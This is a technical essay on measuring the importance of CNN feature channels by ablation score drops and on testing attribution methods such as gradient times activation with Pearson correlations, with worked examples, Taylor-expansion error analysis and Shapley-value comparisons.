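# Ablation score drop as the reference for feature channel importance, and Pearson correlation as the test of attribution methods

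## How the score drop and the Pearson correlation are computed

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a statistical model most often used to classify images. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, that are high where the filter's pattern appears. This grid is called a channel (papers also call it a feature map, a filter or a unit), and its numbers are called activations. VGG-16, an image classifier that researchers have long used as a test bed, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, each a 14 by 14 grid for an image of standard size. Later layers combine the channels into one score per class, and a final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

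An attribution method estimates how much each part of a network's input or internal features, such as a pixel or a channel, contributed to one output of the network. For channels, it returns one number per channel. The output being explained is the decision score. This is usually the class score before the softmax, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell.

Nobody knows in advance how much each channel contributes to a decision. Suppose a method gives a large number to a channel that responds to carpet, in a photograph of a dog. The method may be wrong, or the network may rely on carpet. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call it "notoriously hard to distinguish strange model behavior from a bad feature importance technique". So researchers want a second measure of a channel's contribution that does not depend on the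 attribution method. A common choice is ablation, which overwrites the channel with a value that carries none of its information about the image and then runs the rest of the network. The score drop is the amount by which the decision score falls. It is negative if the score rises, which happens when the channel was evidence against the class.

Ablation replaces a channel's activations with other values. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses an average activation, which keeps the channel near its usual level while removing what was particular to the image. Activation patching, a related method, replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on a different, chosen input, and measures the change in output.

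The estimates under test are often some form of gradient times activation. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the decision score with respect to each activation, that is, how fast the score would move if that activation rose a little. Multiply each activation by its derivative and add up over the channel:

e_k = Σ_p a_k(p) · ∂f/∂a_k(p)

where a_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p and f is the decision score. Some versions take the average over positions instead of the sum. Within one layer this makes no difference to a correlation, since every channel has the same number of positions. A channel with strong activations gets a small estimate if the score barely reacts to them, and a channel gets a negative one if raising it would lower the score.

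### The protocol

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) make this comparison in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*. Their method, gradient-based activation propagation, splits a network's decision into contributions from the channels of a lower layer. It then treats the most important of those channels as decisions and splits them into contributions from channels further down. They check the estimates for one image and one layer l as follows.

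1. Run the image through the intact network and record the decision score f.
2. Set channel k of layer l to its average activation, and leave the other channels of the layer alone.
3. Run the network again from there and record the new score, f̂_k.
4. Take the difference as the contribution of channel k.
5. Restore the channel and do the same for every other channel in the layer.
6. Compute the Pearson correlation between the list of drops and the list of estimates.

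The score drop is then

d_k = f − f̂_k

and the correlation, with d̄ and ē for the averages of the two lists, is

r = Σ_k (d_k − d̄)(e_k − ē) / √[ Σ_k (d_k − d̄)² · Σ_k (e_k − ē)² ]

The numerator grows when channels with an above-average drop also have an above-average estimate. The denominator rescales the result so that it falls between −1 and 1, with 1 for two lists that lie exactly on a rising straight line. (Cheng and colleagues call the σ in their version of the formula the variance. It has to be the standard deviation, or the result would not stay within those bounds.)

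Suppose a layer has four channels and the intact network gives the class "dog" a score of 12. Ablating each channel in turn gives scores of 9, 11, 12 and 13, so the drops are 3, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the attribution method estimated the contributions as 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Both lists average 0.75. The numerator of the Pearson correlation is 5.25 and the denominator is about 5.33, so r ≈ 0.98. In a real layer the lists have hundreds of entries, and each image has its own pair of lists. For a text classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues compute one coefficient per input and report the average over 100 inputs.

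Cheng and colleagues work their way down the network, so f can be the response of a single unit in a later layer as well as a class score. Suppose a channel near the top of VGG-16 matters for "dog" and seems to respond to snouts. Its response becomes the new f, and the protocol measures how far that response falls when each channel of a lower layer is set to its average. The procedure is otherwise the same, but the result now measures importance to the snout unit. A lower channel can be vital to that unit and matter little to the class score if other units also provide evidence for the class.

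### An average of what?

In defining the protocol, Cheng and colleagues do not state what a channel's average activation is averaged over, which a reader would need to know to repeat the protocol. The average could be over the channel's positions in the present image, or over a dataset, with either one average for the whole channel or a separate one for each position.

The two readings describe different experiments. An average over a dataset contains no information about the present image, or almost none if the image belongs to the dataset. An average over positions removes the information about where the channel responded to the image but keeps how strongly it responded, so it is only a partial ablation in the usual sense of the word.

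How much this matters depends on the architecture. Some networks, such as ResNets, average each last-layer channel over all positions and feed those averages to a linear classifier. The class score then depends on each channel only through its average, so replacing the value at every position with that average leaves the score unchanged. Every drop in the layer would be zero, and the correlation would be undefined. VGG-16 instead passes its last convolutional layer to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for separate regions of the grid. Drops under the position reading would in general differ from zero there, but they would still measure less than the channel's whole contribution.

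The code would show which replacement value these experiments used. The abstract of the journal version, *Deeply Explain CNN Via Hierarchical Decomposition* (2023), promises data and source code on a project page, but the text of that page, by Cheng and colleagues, points readers to an online demo and doesn't mention code. Until the code is available, it seems safest to treat both readings as possible.

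The term "average activation" is also easy to misread because it has two meanings. In the equations for their estimate, Cheng and colleagues use "activation" for the product of gradient and feature value, and the "average activation" entry in their table of correlations is one way of computing that estimate. In the protocol, the average activation that overwrites the channel must be an average of plain feature values, since a product with a gradient would make no sense as input to the next layer. The table therefore compares ways of computing the estimate, not replacement values for the channel.

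### Why estimate at all, and why trust ablation

Even if the score drop is the true contribution, attribution methods are useful because score drops are slow to compute. Ablation needs a separate run for every channel, so a layer of 512 channels takes 512 runs per image, plus one with the network intact. A gradient takes one forward and one backward run and gives the derivatives for all the channels at once. On VGG-16, Cheng and colleagues put the time per image at about 10 seconds for the score drops and about 50 milliseconds for their estimates, a factor of 200. For a thousand images, that is nearly three hours against less than a minute. The correlation therefore tests whether a fast calculation reproduces the score drops, and how much the result matters depends on whether the score drop is a good measure of channel importance.

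There is a fairly strong initial case for using the ablation score drop as the reference for a channel's importance. The experimenter changes one channel, holds the rest of the layer fixed, and measures how the score changes. The result depends only on what the network computes and requires no human labels. This is an advantage over the other easy check, which compares an explanation with boxes that people have drawn around the object. A method can do well on that check by highlighting the dog in every picture, including pictures where the network relied on the carpet.

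Dhamdhere and colleagues state the premise more cautiously than many later researchers. They expect removing a hidden unit to have a "somewhat commensurate" effect on the score, citing Morcos and colleagues' *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They add that the network's nonlinearity will distort the comparison, because units are ablated one at a time. The drops also depend on the choice of replacement value, which is a further weakness. Calling the score drop "ground truth" therefore overstates its reliability, even if it is the best reference that most of these experiments have.

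### Where the practice comes from

In 1988, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky used the same idea to prune small networks. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. This is a score drop with the sign reversed, since error rises where a score falls, and it uses training error instead of the score for one input. Measuring it directly also requires one pass through the data for every unit, so they approximated it. They multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is removed, and took the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient at 1. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the unit's activation times the derivative of the error with respect to the activation, so they were already using gradient times activation to approximate ablation.

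Cheng and colleagues cite three more recent works for the practice of measuring a channel's contribution by removing it, though the three do not all use the same method. Dhamdhere and colleagues' method is the closest to theirs. It defines the "ablation score" as the drop in the pre-softmax score of the top predicted label when one filter is switched off, and Dhamdhere and colleagues also report Pearson correlations between these drops and several kinds of estimate. But they switch a filter off by setting its bias term to minus infinity, which amounts to zero ablation in a network whose units output zero for any negative input. Cheng and colleagues use the mean instead of zero, a change they either made themselves or took from another source.

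Another of the three, Bau and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), belongs to a line of work that measures how ablation affects accuracy. An earlier example, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), ablates one unit at a time, runs the whole validation set through the network, and records how many more images the network gets wrong, overall and for each class. Removing a single unit tended to reduce overall accuracy only slightly, but reduced it a good deal for a subset of classes. This method measures a unit's importance to the classifier across many images. It can easily miss the unit's effect on a single image, because a class score may fall a long way before another class overtakes it, and accuracy does not change until then.

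In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs in which each filter of the top convolutional layer responds to one part of an animal. They then assigned the filters to parts, which for birds were the breast, forehead, nape and tail. They measured the "ground-truth contribution" of a part by removing the activations of all the filters assigned to it and computing y − ŷ, the class score before removal minus the score after. This is the formula of Cheng and colleagues, applied to a group of channels instead of one.

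For single filters, though, Zhang and colleagues take gradient times activation as the true contribution, without ablation. They justify this by observing that, for any given image, the layers above the top convolutional layer act as a linear function of that layer's activations plus a constant, with the gradient as the weights. They then grade their decision tree by how well the contributions it assigns overlap with these values. The leaves of the tree use each image's own gradient as their weights, so they necessarily score a perfect 1.00 on every network and dataset. Cheng and colleagues cite this work but treat the same kind of quantity as an estimate, which they check against ablation.

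## When the score drop equals a channel's contribution, and when it does not

The easiest decision score to analyse is a weighted sum of the channels:

f = Σ_k w_k a_k + b

Each channel k has one activation a_k and one weight w_k, and b is a constant. The class score of a ResNet, for example, has this form, where a_k is the average of last-layer channel k over all positions.

The score f here is the sum of b and a term w_k a_k for each channel k. Each term is unaffected by the other channels, so it is hard to dispute that channel k contributes w_k a_k. Zero ablation removes that term, so the score drops by w_k a_k. Gradient times activation also equals w_k a_k, because the derivative of f with respect to a_k is w_k. The estimate therefore equals the drop for every channel, and the Pearson correlation is 1.

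Without multiplication by the activation, the gradient can rank channels' contributions in the wrong order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 dollars in x₂. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar would earn more in x₂, but x₁ produced 105,000 dollars of the final capital and x₂ only 10,000.

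Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, prove a more general version of the linear result. It applies to concepts, which are directions in activation space. A concept may combine many channels, and a single channel is the simplest case. They write an image's activations as a sum of concepts, each multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly it is present. If a linear layer follows, a concept contributes its coefficient times the layer's weight for its direction.

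In this case, four attribution methods return this contribution, up to a positive factor and an added constant: gradient times input, occlusion (zeroing one concept at a time), integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value) and RISE (which averages the score over random maskings of the other concepts). To test a method, Fel and colleagues zero random groups of concepts and correlate the score drop with the sum of the group's estimates. All four methods get a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, as does any method whose estimates are a positive multiple of the contribution plus a constant.

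So when the last layer is linear, a perfect correlation follows from the algebra. The correlation test can detect a method that leaves out the activation, but a perfect score is not a reason to prefer any of those four methods over the others.

### Mean ablation needs a different estimate

The proof by Fel and colleagues uses zero as the replacement value throughout. If the experimenter writes the channel's average m_k in its place, the term w_k a_k becomes w_k m_k, and the drop is

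d_k = w_k (a_k − m_k)

A small example shows how far this can be from gradient times activation.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Activation on this image | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average activation | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Drop under zero ablation | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Drop under mean ablation | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient times activation gives 6, 4 and −1. These values have a correlation of 1 with the zero-ablation drops but about 0.53 with the mean-ablation drops, even though the network is linear and the estimate is correct.

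Channel 2 has the largest activation of the three, but that activation equals its average, so mean ablation changes nothing. Channel 3 is evidence against the class. Its activation on this image is below average, so mean ablation raises it and lowers the score, and its drop changes sign.

Both lists are correct, but they measure different things. The zero-ablation drops add up to 9, the whole score apart from the constant b. The mean-ablation drops add up to 5, which is how much this image's score exceeds the score with every channel at its average. A channel that always has the value 4 behaves like part of b, and whether it contributes to this particular decision depends on what the reader wants explained. For the test, the estimate and the reference should measure the same thing. The matching estimate for mean ablation is gradient times (activation − mean), which gives 4, 0 and 1 here.

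*Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* compares gradient times activation with mean ablation, but the derivation Cheng and colleagues give for their estimate supports zero ablation instead. They consider a strong, positive response in one layer. The ReLU (which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone) passes it on unchanged, and the response is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. Each channel's term in that sum is its gradient times its activation, and setting the channel to zero removes that term. Dhamdhere and colleagues switch filters off completely, so they compare gradient times activation with zero ablation, the reference that matches it.

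In a linear layer, gradient times activation differs from the mean-ablation drop by w_k m_k, so the difference is small if the average m_k is near zero. This is plausible in upper layers when the average is taken over a dataset, because a channel that responds to snouts, for example, is inactive on most images. If its activation is 5 on 2% of images and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1. Changing the averages in the table to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 gives mean-ablation drops of 5.8, 3.8 and −0.9, and their correlation with gradient times activation rises above 0.999.

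Lower layers are less sparse because edges and patches of colour appear in nearly every photograph. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that nearly all channels in an early layer of VGG-16 had a positive estimate, compared with a much smaller share in the last convolutional layer. This evidence is indirect because the sign of an estimate depends on the gradient as well as the activation. The high correlations they report also suggest that the mismatch was small in their experiments, but the correlations would be just as high if w_k m_k were large and about equal for all channels. Checking the averages themselves would settle whether the mismatch was small.

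If ablation instead replaces each activation with ā_k, the channel's average over its own positions, every drop in the last layer of a ResNet is zero, while the estimates generally are not. Between convolutional layers, the weights w_k(p) differ from position to position, and the drop is Σ_p w_k(p) (a_k(p) − ā_k). To match it, the estimate has to subtract ā_k from the activation before multiplying by the gradient.

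### Curves and kinks

Most scores are not linear in the channels. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, shows what the estimate leaves out. Let c be the replacement value and δ = a − c the change that ablation makes to channel k, as a list with one entry per position. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the channel's activations, and H the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. With the other channels fixed,

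d_k = f(a) − f(a − δ) = g·δ − ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The first term is gradient times (activation − replacement value). It is gradient times activation when c = 0 and the corresponding estimate for mean ablation when c = m. The second term is the leading error.

If the score is f = a² and the channel's activation is a = 3, zero ablation lowers the score by 9. The derivative is 6, so gradient times activation is 18, twice the drop. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ · 2 · 3² = 9, and subtracting it from 18 gives the actual drop of 9. If the score flattens out as the activation grows, the second derivative is negative and gradient times activation is smaller than the drop.

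*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies this expansion to language models, where researchers often replace activation patching with its first-order estimate, called attribution patching. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order term. A score near 0 means the leading error is small relative to the estimate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the squared channel, the score is 9/18 = 0.5. Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term without writing out the whole Hessian, using about three times as much compute as one backward pass.

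The Hessian depends on the whole network after the component, so the curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute for it. When Zhang and Wang tried to correct the estimates with this local curvature, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

The analysis assumes that the score is smooth, meaning that its second derivatives exist and are continuous. Many language models come close enough to this, but VGG-16 does not, because it is built from ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Its pre-softmax score is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Within one piece the score is linear in the channel, so the first-order estimate is exact. The second derivative is zero within each piece and does not exist at the kinks. All of the estimate's error comes from kinks between the activation and its replacement, so the reliability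 score would be zero for almost every channel, including those whose estimates are badly wrong.

Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3), with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1. Its output is 2 and its slope with respect to a₁ is 1, so gradient times activation is 4. Setting a₁ to zero makes the unit's input −2 and its output 0, so the drop is 2. Gradient times activation overestimates the drop because it applies the slope of 1 over the whole range from a₁ = 4 to 0, but the slope is 0 once a₁ falls below 2.

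Ablating a channel can also switch a unit on. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂), with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. The ReLU's input is −1, so its output and both gradients are 0, and the estimate for a₂ is also 0. Ablating a₂ raises the output to 2, a drop of −2. Channel 2 was suppressing the unit, which cannot be detected from gradients at the current activations.

Max-pooling causes similar errors. If a pooling window holds the values 5 and 4, and the 5 comes entirely from channel k, the gradient flows only to the 5, so the estimate is 5. Without channel k, the 4 becomes the largest value, so the pooled value falls by only 1.

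Ancona and colleagues give an exact formula that covers all of these cases. The zero-ablation drop is the activation times the average slope of the score as that activation goes from zero to its actual value, with everything else fixed. Gradient times activation uses only the slope at the actual value. For ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3), the slope is 0 while a₁ goes from 0 to 2 and 1 while it goes from 2 to 4. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the activation of 4 gives the correct drop of 2.

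Ablating a whole channel is a large change. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it overwrites 196 activations at once, and any number of later units may switch on or off as a result. The hierarchical decomposition of Cheng and colleagues also goes from one stage of the network to the next, across pooling and several convolutional layers. Their derivation covers only adjacent layers, so they have to defend the longer step on empirical grounds.

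Saturation is the best-known way for the estimate to fail. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes y = 2x and then a function z of y that should level off at 1. They print z = max(y, 1), but this does not saturate at their input of x = 1, where z is 2 and its slope is 1. The argument works with z = min(y, 1), which gives z = 1 and a slope of 0 with respect to y. Gradient times activation then gives y no importance, even though setting y to zero lowers z from 1 to 0.

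Conductance, the paper's own method, also gives y a contribution of 1. It moves the input from a baseline (x = 0 here, or a black image for a photograph classifier) to its actual value and adds up the change in score that passes through the unit, including the change before z levels off.

They also describe the opposite failure. Let z = max(y − 1, 0), with y just above 1, say 1.01. The slope is 1 and gradient times activation is 1.01, but the output is only 0.01, and so is the drop. (The paper puts the input just below 1, where the slope is 0 and the example fails.)

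### Two channels that interact

In the single-channel examples, ablation gives the sensible answer and the gradient does not. With two channels, ablation has problems of its own.

If f = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and both activations are 1, the score is 1. Zero ablation of channel 1 leaves min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so the drop is 0, and the same holds for channel 2. Ablating both lowers the score to 0, so the two channels together account for the entire score, even though removing either one alone changes nothing. This is a simple case of redundancy, and researchers have measured how common redundancy is in trained networks.

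Now let f = a₁a₂, again with both activations at 1. The score is again 1. Ablating either channel reduces it to 0, so each drop is 1 and the two drops add up to 2, twice the original score.

Gradient times activation equals the drop for every channel in both examples. For min(a₁ + a₂, 1), both gradients are 0, so both estimates are 0. For a₁a₂, both gradients are 1, so both estimates are 1. The estimates don't add up to the score in either example, so an estimate can match ablation perfectly while both are a bad way to divide up a decision. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that ablating filters one at a time, as their own experiment does, is much like computing a gradient in one big step, so the comparison artificially favours gradient times activation.

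In the product example the Taylor expansion shows where the extra 1 comes from. If the experimenter ablates both channels together, the joint drop up to second order is

d₁₂ = d₁ + d₂ − δ₁ᵀ H₁₂ δ₂

where H₁₂ holds the second derivatives that involve both channels. For a₁a₂ this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Single-channel ablation never measures the last term, and there is one such term for every pair of channels, or about 131,000 in a layer of 512.

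Ancona and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They require an attribution method's estimates for any group of features to add up to the change in the output when the whole group is set to zero. Single-feature ablation meets this requirement by definition for groups of one. Unless the model behaves linearly, neither ablation nor any of the gradient-based methods in their comparison meets it for groups of every size, because one number per feature cannot describe how features act in combination.

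Game theory has a standard proposal for dividing up a total anyway. Start with all n channels ablated and restore them one at a time, in some order. Channel k gets the amount by which the score rises when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over all n! orders:

φ_k = (1/n!) Σ_orders [f(channels before k, and k) − f(channels before k)]

In both examples it is 0.5 per channel. With min(a₁ + a₂, 1), the first channel added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. With a₁a₂, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each channel comes first in one of the two orders, so its contributions of 1 and 0 average to 0.5.

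The score drop is how much the score rises when channel k is added last. In a linear score, a channel adds w_k a_k at any point in the order, so the score drop equals the Shapley value. The two differ only when channels interact, which is also when "contribution" stops having one obvious meaning. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, separate the last-place term, which covers 1/n of the orders, from the rest of the Shapley formula. Their claim that leaving one item out cannot give Shapley values except in a degenerate case is too strong, given the linear result.

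| Quantity | Question it answers | min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | a₁a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | How far would the score fall if the present slope held all the way to zero? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score drop | How far does it fall if only this channel goes? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score rise from this channel alone | How far does it rise if only this channel is present? | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
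| Shapley value | What is the channel's share of the total, averaged over all orders? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The case for Shapley values rests on a proof that they are the only rule for dividing a quantity among units that meets four conditions. *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) states these conditions for hidden units. A unit that never affects the quantity gets zero. Interchangeable units get equal shares. If the quantity is a weighted sum of two others, each unit's share is the same weighted sum of its shares of those two. The shares add up to the difference in the quantity between having all the units and having none. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the same formula to single neurons.

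The pruning paper has a small network that shows the difference in numbers. It computes the larger of two inputs, drawn evenly from 0 to 10, as

½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

with a fourth unit that has no effect on the output. The quantity to explain is the mean squared error. The network makes no errors, so the gradient of the error is zero throughout, and gradient-based measures give zero to all four units, including the three that the network needs. Working out the averages, removing the units one at a time raises the error by about 2.1, 2.1, 29.2 and 0. These add up to about 33, whereas removing all of them raises it by 50. The Shapley values are 6.25, 6.25, 37.5 and 0, which do add up to 50. The score drop, here a rise in error, gets the order right and the amounts wrong.

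The score drop distinguishes cases that the Shapley value does not, so the Shapley value is not necessarily the truer measure of a channel's contribution. The drop is 0 for each of two channels that back each other up and 1 for each of two indispensable partners, while the Shapley value is 0.5 for all four. Someone who wants to delete one channel and keep the rest needs the drop, but dividing a decision among the channels requires shares that add up, as Shapley values do.

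Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each unit. Ancona and colleagues put the limit for exact computation at 15 to 20 units and use random sampling beyond that. Most of the subsets leave out a large part of the layer, so the average includes many scores from activations unlike any in training.

Integrated gradients takes less computation than Shapley values and also gives shares that always add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define a channel's share as its value minus its baseline value, times the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel along the straight line from the baseline to the input. When both channels move from 0 to 1 together, each gets 0.5 for both min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and a₁a₂. These shares match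 the Shapley values, though the two methods differ in general.

### What the score drop assumes

Calling the score drop a channel's contribution assumes a neutral replacement value, little interaction between channels and a meaningful score.

The replacement value is neutral if it represents the absence of what the channel detects. For a channel that outputs zero unless the image contains a snout, zero is neutral and the dataset average is nearly neutral. For a channel that is active on every image, zero may be an input that the later layers have never received. Units in those layers may then switch on or off because the input is unfamiliar, and the score drop will include the effect of those changes. The dataset average keeps the channel at a typical level, but the drop then leaves out whatever the channel contributes to every image. Experiments are needed to measure how much the choice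 of value changes the results in a trained network.

Researchers who prune networks often state openly that they assume parameters don't interact. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) define a parameter's importance as the squared change in error when that parameter is set to zero, "assuming independence of parameters", and estimate it with the same kind of Taylor expansion. Because a filter's contribution changes as other filters are removed, they usually remove only about 2% of the original filters at a time and then measure again. This is a sensible way to handle interaction when the aim is a smaller network, but a researcher who explains one decision from a single round of ablations won't see these changes.

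The score also has to track the network's decision, which the class score before softmax does not always do. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a channel that adds 3 to every class score has a drop of 3 for "dog" but no influence on whether the network answers "dog". Using the difference between two class scores, such as "dog" minus "wolf", removes this shared part, and the drop then measures the channel's effect on the choice between them. Scores that can take only two values are worse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that if the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, removing one item makes that item look either critical or irrelevant.

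## What a Pearson correlation shows and what it hides

Even if the score drops measure contribution fairly, a single coefficient discards most of the information in the two lists of several hundred numbers it compares. The four channels from the start have drops of 3, 1, 0 and −1 and estimates of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a Pearson correlation of 0.98. The correlation stays the same if every estimate is doubled, or if 3 is subtracted from every estimate to give −1, −2, −2.5 and −3.5. With those last estimates, all four channels appear to be evidence against "dog", including the one whose ablation lowers the score by 3 points.

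For any two lists u and v, and constants a ≠ 0 and b,

ρ(u, a·v + b) = sign(a) · ρ(u, v)

The formula subtracts each list's mean, which cancels b, and divides by each list's spread, which cancels the size of a, so only the sign of a affects the coefficient. This is convenient for comparing methods whose outputs have different units. However, estimates can also get a high coefficient when they are all twice as large as they should be, or shifted so far that their signs are wrong.

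Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, state this property as a lemma because they rely on it to train an estimator. They study models that answer questions about an image by writing out their reasoning. To find out which image region a reasoning step relied on, one can block the model's attention to each region in turn and measure how far the log-probability of the text drops, but this takes one run per region. Their estimator instead predicts the drops from attention weights, which the model has already computed. It is a weighted sum with one coefficient per attention head, and training adjusts the coefficients to maximise the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual drops over 32 random combinations of blocked regions per example.

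With this objective, the estimator doesn't have to learn how to convert attention weights, which are fractions, into differences of log-probability. Kang and colleagues prove that if the expected drop is a linear function of the attention features, maximising the correlation recovers the right coefficients up to a common factor. That factor doesn't affect their two main tests, Spearman correlation and the drop after blocking the five top-ranked regions. However, a predicted value of 0.3 doesn't mean a drop of 0.3. Because training computes the correlation separately for each example, the ratio of actual to predicted drops can also vary between examples without penalty. Kang and colleagues call the resulting region totals "calibrated", but the objective gives no reason to expect them to be.

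If the estimates are rescaled and shifted to fit the actual score drops as closely as possible, the remaining mean squared error is 1 − r² times the variance of the drops. At r = 0.9, that is 19% of the variance, or a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations. At r = 0.8, it is 36%, or 0.6 standard deviations. But finding the best rescaling and shift requires measuring some actual drops, which the estimates were meant to avoid.

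### One channel can decide the result

Suppose a layer has 100 channels. For 99 of them the estimates and the drops are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The last channel has an estimate of 20 and a drop of 20. Both lists then have a mean of 0.2, and

r = (20² − 100 · 0.2²) / (99 + 20² − 100 · 0.2²) = 396 / 495 = 0.80

Without the last channel, the coefficient is 0. A method can therefore reach a correlation of 0.80 even when its estimates are useless for 99% of the layer's channels.

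A single channel can also lower the coefficient. If the estimates equal the drops for 99 channels, but the last channel has a drop of 20 and an estimate of 0, as can happen with saturation, the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.45.

Real layers are likely to have such long tails, though their length would have to be measured layer by layer. One reason is that gradient times activation is a product, and products often take extreme values. For example, the product of two independent, normally distributed quantities with mean 0 lies more than four standard deviations from zero about a hundred times as often as a normally distributed quantity does. Another reason is that most upper-layer channels are inactive on any one image, while a few have large values, often at many positions, so summing over positions widens the gap between those few and the rest.

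The method finds the channel that mattered most, which is why the correlation is as high as 0.80. The coefficient would be misleading as evidence for a ranking of the other 99 channels, or for a picture that shows the top ten as the network's reasons.

### Which channels and which images

Some researchers compare only the top-ranked channels, since these are the ones an explanation displays. This changes the coefficient even when the estimates are just as accurate. If both lists follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation within the tenth of channels with the highest estimates is only about 0.65, because the errors stay the same size while the estimates cover a narrower range. A long tail can reverse the effect. In the example with the channel at (20, 20), keeping the ten highest estimates raises the coefficient from 0.80 to roughly 0.99, because the outlier is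 now one of only ten points. A coefficient over selected channels is therefore not comparable with one over the whole layer.

Pooling channels from different layers can produce a high correlation from differences between the layers alone. Suppose two layers have equal numbers of channels, and estimates and drops are uncorrelated within each layer. If both quantities have a standard deviation of 1 in each layer, but average 0 in one layer and 4 in the other, the pooled correlation is 0.8. Pooling images can also lower the correlation. If the drops equal the estimates on one image and are five times the estimates on another, the correlation is 1 on each image. If the estimates also have mean 0 and the same spread on both images, the pooled correlation is only 0.83.

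The pooled coefficient is the right one for comparing a channel's estimates on different images. For explaining images one at a time, a better method is to compute a coefficient for each image and average them, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for their text classifier. A third procedure averages each channel's drops and estimates over all the images, then correlates the averages. This tests the estimates of a channel's general importance, and errors on single images can cancel out.

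Averaging coefficients over images can hide the images where a method fails. A mean of 0.80 may come from images that are all near 0.80, or from 90% of images at 0.95 and 10% at −0.55, where the method would mislead. Statisticians often average Fisher's z, artanh(r), instead and then transform the mean back to a correlation. For coefficients of 0.99 and 0.50, the plain mean is about 0.75 and the Fisher mean is 0.92, so readers need to know which one a paper used.

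Channels that are inactive on an image raise a different problem. Under zero ablation, an inactive channel has a drop of exactly 0, and gradient times activation also gives exactly 0. Suppose 80 of 100 channels are like this, and the other 20 have positive drops and estimates, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, that are uncorrelated with each other. The Pearson correlation over all 100 is 0.76. The Spearman correlation is even higher, about 0.98, since the 20 active channels outrank the 80 inactive ones in both lists. Switching to ranks, the usual remedy for outliers, makes this problem worse. The agreement on the inactive channels is real, but any estimate that multiplies by the activation gets it for free. (Under mean ablation the drop of an inactive channel is zero only if its average is zero or the score does not react to it, so the points spread out a little.)

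A correlation of 0 is not always the right baseline. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, random region scores reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.3 with the actual ablation effects, where unrelated scores should average 0. Region size may be the cause. If the random scores are totals over the patches in a region, larger regions get higher totals, and blocking a larger region also tends to lower the model's score more. For channels, the activation without the gradient is a suitable baseline. The part of a method's correlation that this baseline already achieves does not come from the gradient.

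In theory, a coefficient is more precise when it is computed from more channels. The standard 95% interval takes artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) and transforms both ends back. For r = 0.80 this gives 0.34 to 0.95 with 10 channels, 0.69 to 0.87 with 64, and 0.77 to 0.83 with 512. The formula assumes independent pairs from a normal distribution, and channels in one layer satisfy neither condition. In the long-tail example it gives 0.72 to 0.86, although removing one channel brings the coefficient to 0. The bootstrap reflects this uncertainty better. It repeatedly draws 100 channels at random with replacement and recomputes r each time. About 37% of the draws miss the outlier, and their coefficients lie near 0.

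Readers usually want to know how the method would do on new images, and an interval for that should come from resampling images. Often, then, neither interval is the one they need. The 512 channels of a layer are all the channels it has, so for one image there is no larger population to generalise to.

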